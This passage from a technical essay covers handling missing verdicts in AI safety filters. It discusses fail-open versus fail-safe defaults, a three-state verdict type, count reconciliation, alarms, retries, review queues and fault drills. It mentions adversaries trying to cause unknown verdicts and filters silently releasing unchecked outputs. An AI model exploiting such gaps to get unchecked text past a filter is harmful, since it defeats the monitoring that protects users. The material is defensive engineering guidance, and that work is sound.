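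*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) even found the reverse in some models. Across 1.9 million responses in ten languages, 22 of the 61 model configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 Grok configurations. But responses were less consistent in languages with little training data, where the same prompt more often got a safe answer on one run and an unsafe one on the next.

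It is less clear that verdicts go missing more often in such languages. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that most models used as judges rarely gave unparseable replies, but some combinations of model, language and prompt failed often. In *Mind the Language Gap* (2025), a study of social bias in six European languages, many failures came from questions that demanded a structured answer such as JSON. Those questions were mostly about sexism and racism, so failures clustered in those topics because of the format. Other work finds wrong verdicts rather than missing ones. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its guard model misses substantially more harmful content in Hindi and Thai than in European languages, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

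An operator therefore can't take h from the literature, and an adversary may also try to cause missing verdicts, which would raise h. The best remedy is to review a random sample of the unknown outputs from each cause separately. Suppose 24 of the 40 in the invented run were timeouts, all harmless, and the other 16 were refusals, 10 of them harmful. The overall h of 0.25 would describe neither group, because h would be 0 for the timeouts and 0.625 for the refusals.

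Even so, 24 harmless timeouts aren't enough to justify releasing every future one. To be 95 percent confident that h is below the 0.99 percent threshold, a reviewer would have to read about 300 randomly chosen timeouts without finding a harmful one.

### Fail-safe defaults and the cost of withholding

Saltzer and Schroeder made the classic argument for withholding in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". In a safety filter, that means an allow rule. They argued that a large system will always contain objects nobody has considered properly, so it is safer to refuse access to them.

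They also argued that mistakes are easier to find this way. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should have access, and somebody soon notices, but a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let in people it should keep out, and nobody may ever notice during normal use.

This second argument assumes that somebody is waiting for the result. A chatbot user who gets no answer may complain, but nobody notices when a WHERE clause drops a row from a batch of 100,000. An allow rule in a batch job therefore needs its own way of reporting what it withheld.

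The main objection to the principle is that a service that often withholds answers isn't much use. Computer security has long recognised this as a harm, and *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists unauthorized denial of use as a category of security violation, alongside unauthorized release and modification of information. For the same reason, Cloudflare's bot classifier now fails open if it can't use the last good configuration.

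Withholding can also hurt the person who asked. Someone might ask what to do after an overdose, or whether two medicines are safe together, and a filter trained to catch dangerous advice could well have trouble with either question. Suppose withholding a harmless answer in such a service is half as bad as releasing a harmful one, so C is 50 and L is 100. The threshold rises to one third. With h at 0.25, releasing does an average harm of 25 per output and withholding does 37.5, so the service should release its unknown outputs even though a quarter of them are harmful.

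People don't always agree on how serious these harms are. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), two annotators decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences by weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They agreed on 85 percent of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was a moderate 0.46.

An operator can often reduce C. If the medical service replaced the withheld answer with a fixed message giving an emergency number, C might fall from 50 to 5. Withholding would then lead to a loss of 3.75 per output, again much less than the loss from releasing. The fixed message doesn't need to be checked by a classifier, because a person has approved it in advance.

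Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which people can open from the inside but not from the outside. The door pictured also has an alarm. Similarly, a filter that must fail open can alert an operator when it releases text without a verdict.

### A separate state for "unknown"

Whichever option an operator chooses, the program has to preserve the difference between an unknown verdict and the other two. A Boolean can't do this reliably, because every line of code that reads it has to choose True or False. A separate type with three values can:

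```python
from enum import Enum
from typing import assert_never

class Verdict(Enum):
    SAFE = "safe"
    UNSAFE = "unsafe"
    UNKNOWN = "unknown"

    def __bool__(self):
        raise TypeError("compare with a named verdict")

def action(v: Verdict) -> str:
    match v:
        case Verdict.SAFE:
            return "release"
        case Verdict.UNSAFE:
            return "block"
        case Verdict.UNKNOWN:
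            return "hold"
        case _:
            assert_never(v)
```

If an engineer deletes the case for `UNKNOWN`, a type checker reports an error before the program runs. The `__bool__` method raises an exception if code tests a verdict directly, as in `if verdict: release()`. Without that method, Python would treat every verdict as true, and the line would release all 1,000 outputs, including those judged unsafe.

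The type helps only if the parser uses it correctly. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support* describes judges that return valid JSON with empty fields. A parser that checks only for valid JSON would accept these replies, so the parser must also require one of the expected labels and return `UNKNOWN` for anything else. It should store the cause alongside the verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues record refusals separately from unparseable replies, because counting a refusal as a formatting error would lead an engineer to look for a bug that doesn't exist.

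A score can hide missing verdicts too. In *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge computer code, one model gave a readable verdict only 43 percent of the time. It still scored well on a common measure of ranking quality, because that measure in effect treated each unreadable reply as a tie. The paper recommends reporting the share of readable replies next to the score.

### Counts that must reconcile

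An operator can check for lost verdicts with a simple sum:

released + blocked + unknown = total

"Released" means sent after a safe verdict, and "blocked" means held after an unsafe one. An output with no verdict counts as "unknown" whether the filter sends it or holds it. In the invented run, 900 released, 60 blocked and 40 unknown outputs add up to 1,000.

The total has to come from somewhere other than the classifier, such as the log of the model that wrote the outputs. Suppose again that 25 of the 40 unknown outputs have a verdict row containing NULL and 15 have no row. The table shows what different ways of counting would give:

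| How the program counts | Released | Blocked | Unknown | Sum | Gap from 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| every output, with three verdicts | 900 | 60 | 40 | 1,000 | 0 |
| only outputs with a verdict row | 900 | 60 | 25 | 985 | 15 |
| only safe and unsafe verdicts | 900 | 60 | 0 | 960 | 40 |
| missing verdicts stored as "safe" | 940 | 60 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

In the second row, an operator who also took the total from the verdict table would compare 985 with 985 and find nothing wrong. The last row has no gap even though the program released 40 unchecked outputs. Reconciliation finds verdicts that disappear but not unknown ones that other code has already turned into "safe", so it works only together with a separate unknown state.

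The totals can also match when two errors cancel out, for example if the program loses one output and counts another twice. Comparing the identifiers of the outputs catches both errors.

Two of the studies show that a count can reveal missing verdicts. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, refusals left only four of the six questions in one category scored, and the original report gave an average without mentioning this. The corrected report prints the number of scored questions beside each result, along with a count of refusals. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent items to a judge in batches of 50, and one batch came back eight answers short. They rejected it and sent it again, because the missing answers would have shifted every later label in the batch onto the wrong item.

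### Alarms and limits

Reconciliation reveals the 40 unknown verdicts, but an operator also needs an alarm for when there are too many. If a classifier normally fails on 0.5 percent of outputs, the operator should expect about five unknown verdicts in a batch of 1,000. Fifteen or more would occur by chance less than once in 4,000 batches, so 15 is a reasonable alarm threshold, and the invented run would exceed it.

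An overall rate can hide a complete failure in a small group. If 2 percent of outputs are in Thai and the classifier fails on all of them, the overall rate rises by only about 2 percentage points. The operator should therefore also track the rate by language, length and cause. They should investigate a sudden fall to zero, because a new version of the parser may have started to report unreadable replies as safe. They should also check for a classifier that returns no results at all, since a rate calculated from its own log would be zero divided by zero.

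The operator can also stop a batch job when too many verdicts are missing, as BigQuery does with its error ratio. With a limit of 3 percent on 1,000 outputs, the job stops at the 31st failure. This protects users only if the program releases nothing until the whole batch has passed. Otherwise, hundreds of outputs may go out before the job stops, including some without a verdict if the filter fails open.

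A measurement can similarly require a minimum number of successful verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues' program reports no result for a judge with fewer than 100 independent groups of items. When their API credit ran out partway through a test, two judges had 17 and 80 groups, so the program left both results blank.

### Retries and holding queues

A retry works well when a verdict is missing for a temporary reason. If each call fails independently 4 percent of the time, one retry reduces the expected number of unknown verdicts in 1,000 from 40 to 1.6. Retrying works badly when the text itself causes the failure. *Mind the Language Gap* allowed up to three retries per test, but in one in seven groups of tests, more than 10 percent of the answers were still unusable.

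Retrying also changes h. In the example with 24 timeouts and 16 refusals, suppose a retry gets a verdict for every timeout but none of the refusals. The number of unknown outputs falls from 40 to 16, but h rises from 0.25 to 0.625. An operator who measured h before adding retries would underestimate the risk of releasing the remaining outputs. The program should retry only unknown verdicts. If it retried unsafe ones as well, a harmful output would get several chances to pass.

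A second classifier can help with texts that the first can't score, especially if it comes from a different developer and has different weaknesses. For long texts, the same classifier may be enough if it reads one piece at a time. Chen and colleagues tested this method, choosing the settings based on the text's length, and improved the average result of six guard models by 22 percent without retraining them.

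Outputs that still have no verdict can wait in a holding queue. The program stores each one with its arrival time and the reason it has no verdict, and releases it only after a classifier or a person has found it safe. The queue also needs a rule for outputs that nobody reaches in time. If the program releases them automatically after an hour, the filter still fails open, but with a delay.

Review queues fill quickly during an outage. A service that produces 10,000 outputs an hour and fails to score 4 percent of them adds 400 an hour to the queue. If one person can review 60 an hour, keeping up takes seven people. If the classifier goes down completely, all 10,000 outputs join the queue each hour, and the operator needs a plan for the overflow, such as showing users a fixed message.

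In a streaming chat, the equivalent is a short buffer of text that the program holds before displaying it. *HaloGuard 2.0* recommends one to companies that can't accept any leak of the most severe content. A buffer gives a slow verdict time to arrive, but the program still needs a rule for what to do when no verdict arrives.

### Deliberate fault tests

Ordinary tests don't exercise the path for unknown verdicts, because the classifier answers every time. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that people don't find unwanted access paths in normal use because they don't usually try them. An engineer can test the path for unknown verdicts by replacing the classifier with a dummy that deliberately produces each cause in turn: a timeout, a server error, an empty reply, a refusal and malformed JSON.

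For the invented run, the dummy would return the usual verdicts on 960 outputs and fail on the other 40. If the operator has chosen to hold unknown outputs, the test should end with 900 released, 60 blocked, 40 in the queue and an alarm. If the filter releases 940, it fails open. If it releases 900 but raises no alarm, it withholds the right outputs without alerting the operator.

Coding rules can prevent some of these faults before testing. Cloudflare (2026) now forbids `unwrap()`, the call that crashed its proxy in November 2025, except in tests and build scripts. AI reviewers flag code that appears to break the company's rules. Such a rule covers only mistakes that someone has already thought of. Cloudflare also held a drill in April 2026 for more than 200 staff to practise using emergency access to its systems. A safety team could run a similar drill by switching off a classifier in a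 test environment and measuring how long it takes anyone to notice.

The live system also needs a test, because its settings may differ from the test environment's. An operator can regularly send it a text that the classifier should block and raise an alarm if the text gets through. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a daily test like this would probably have revealed the disabled filters on the first day instead of after eleven months.
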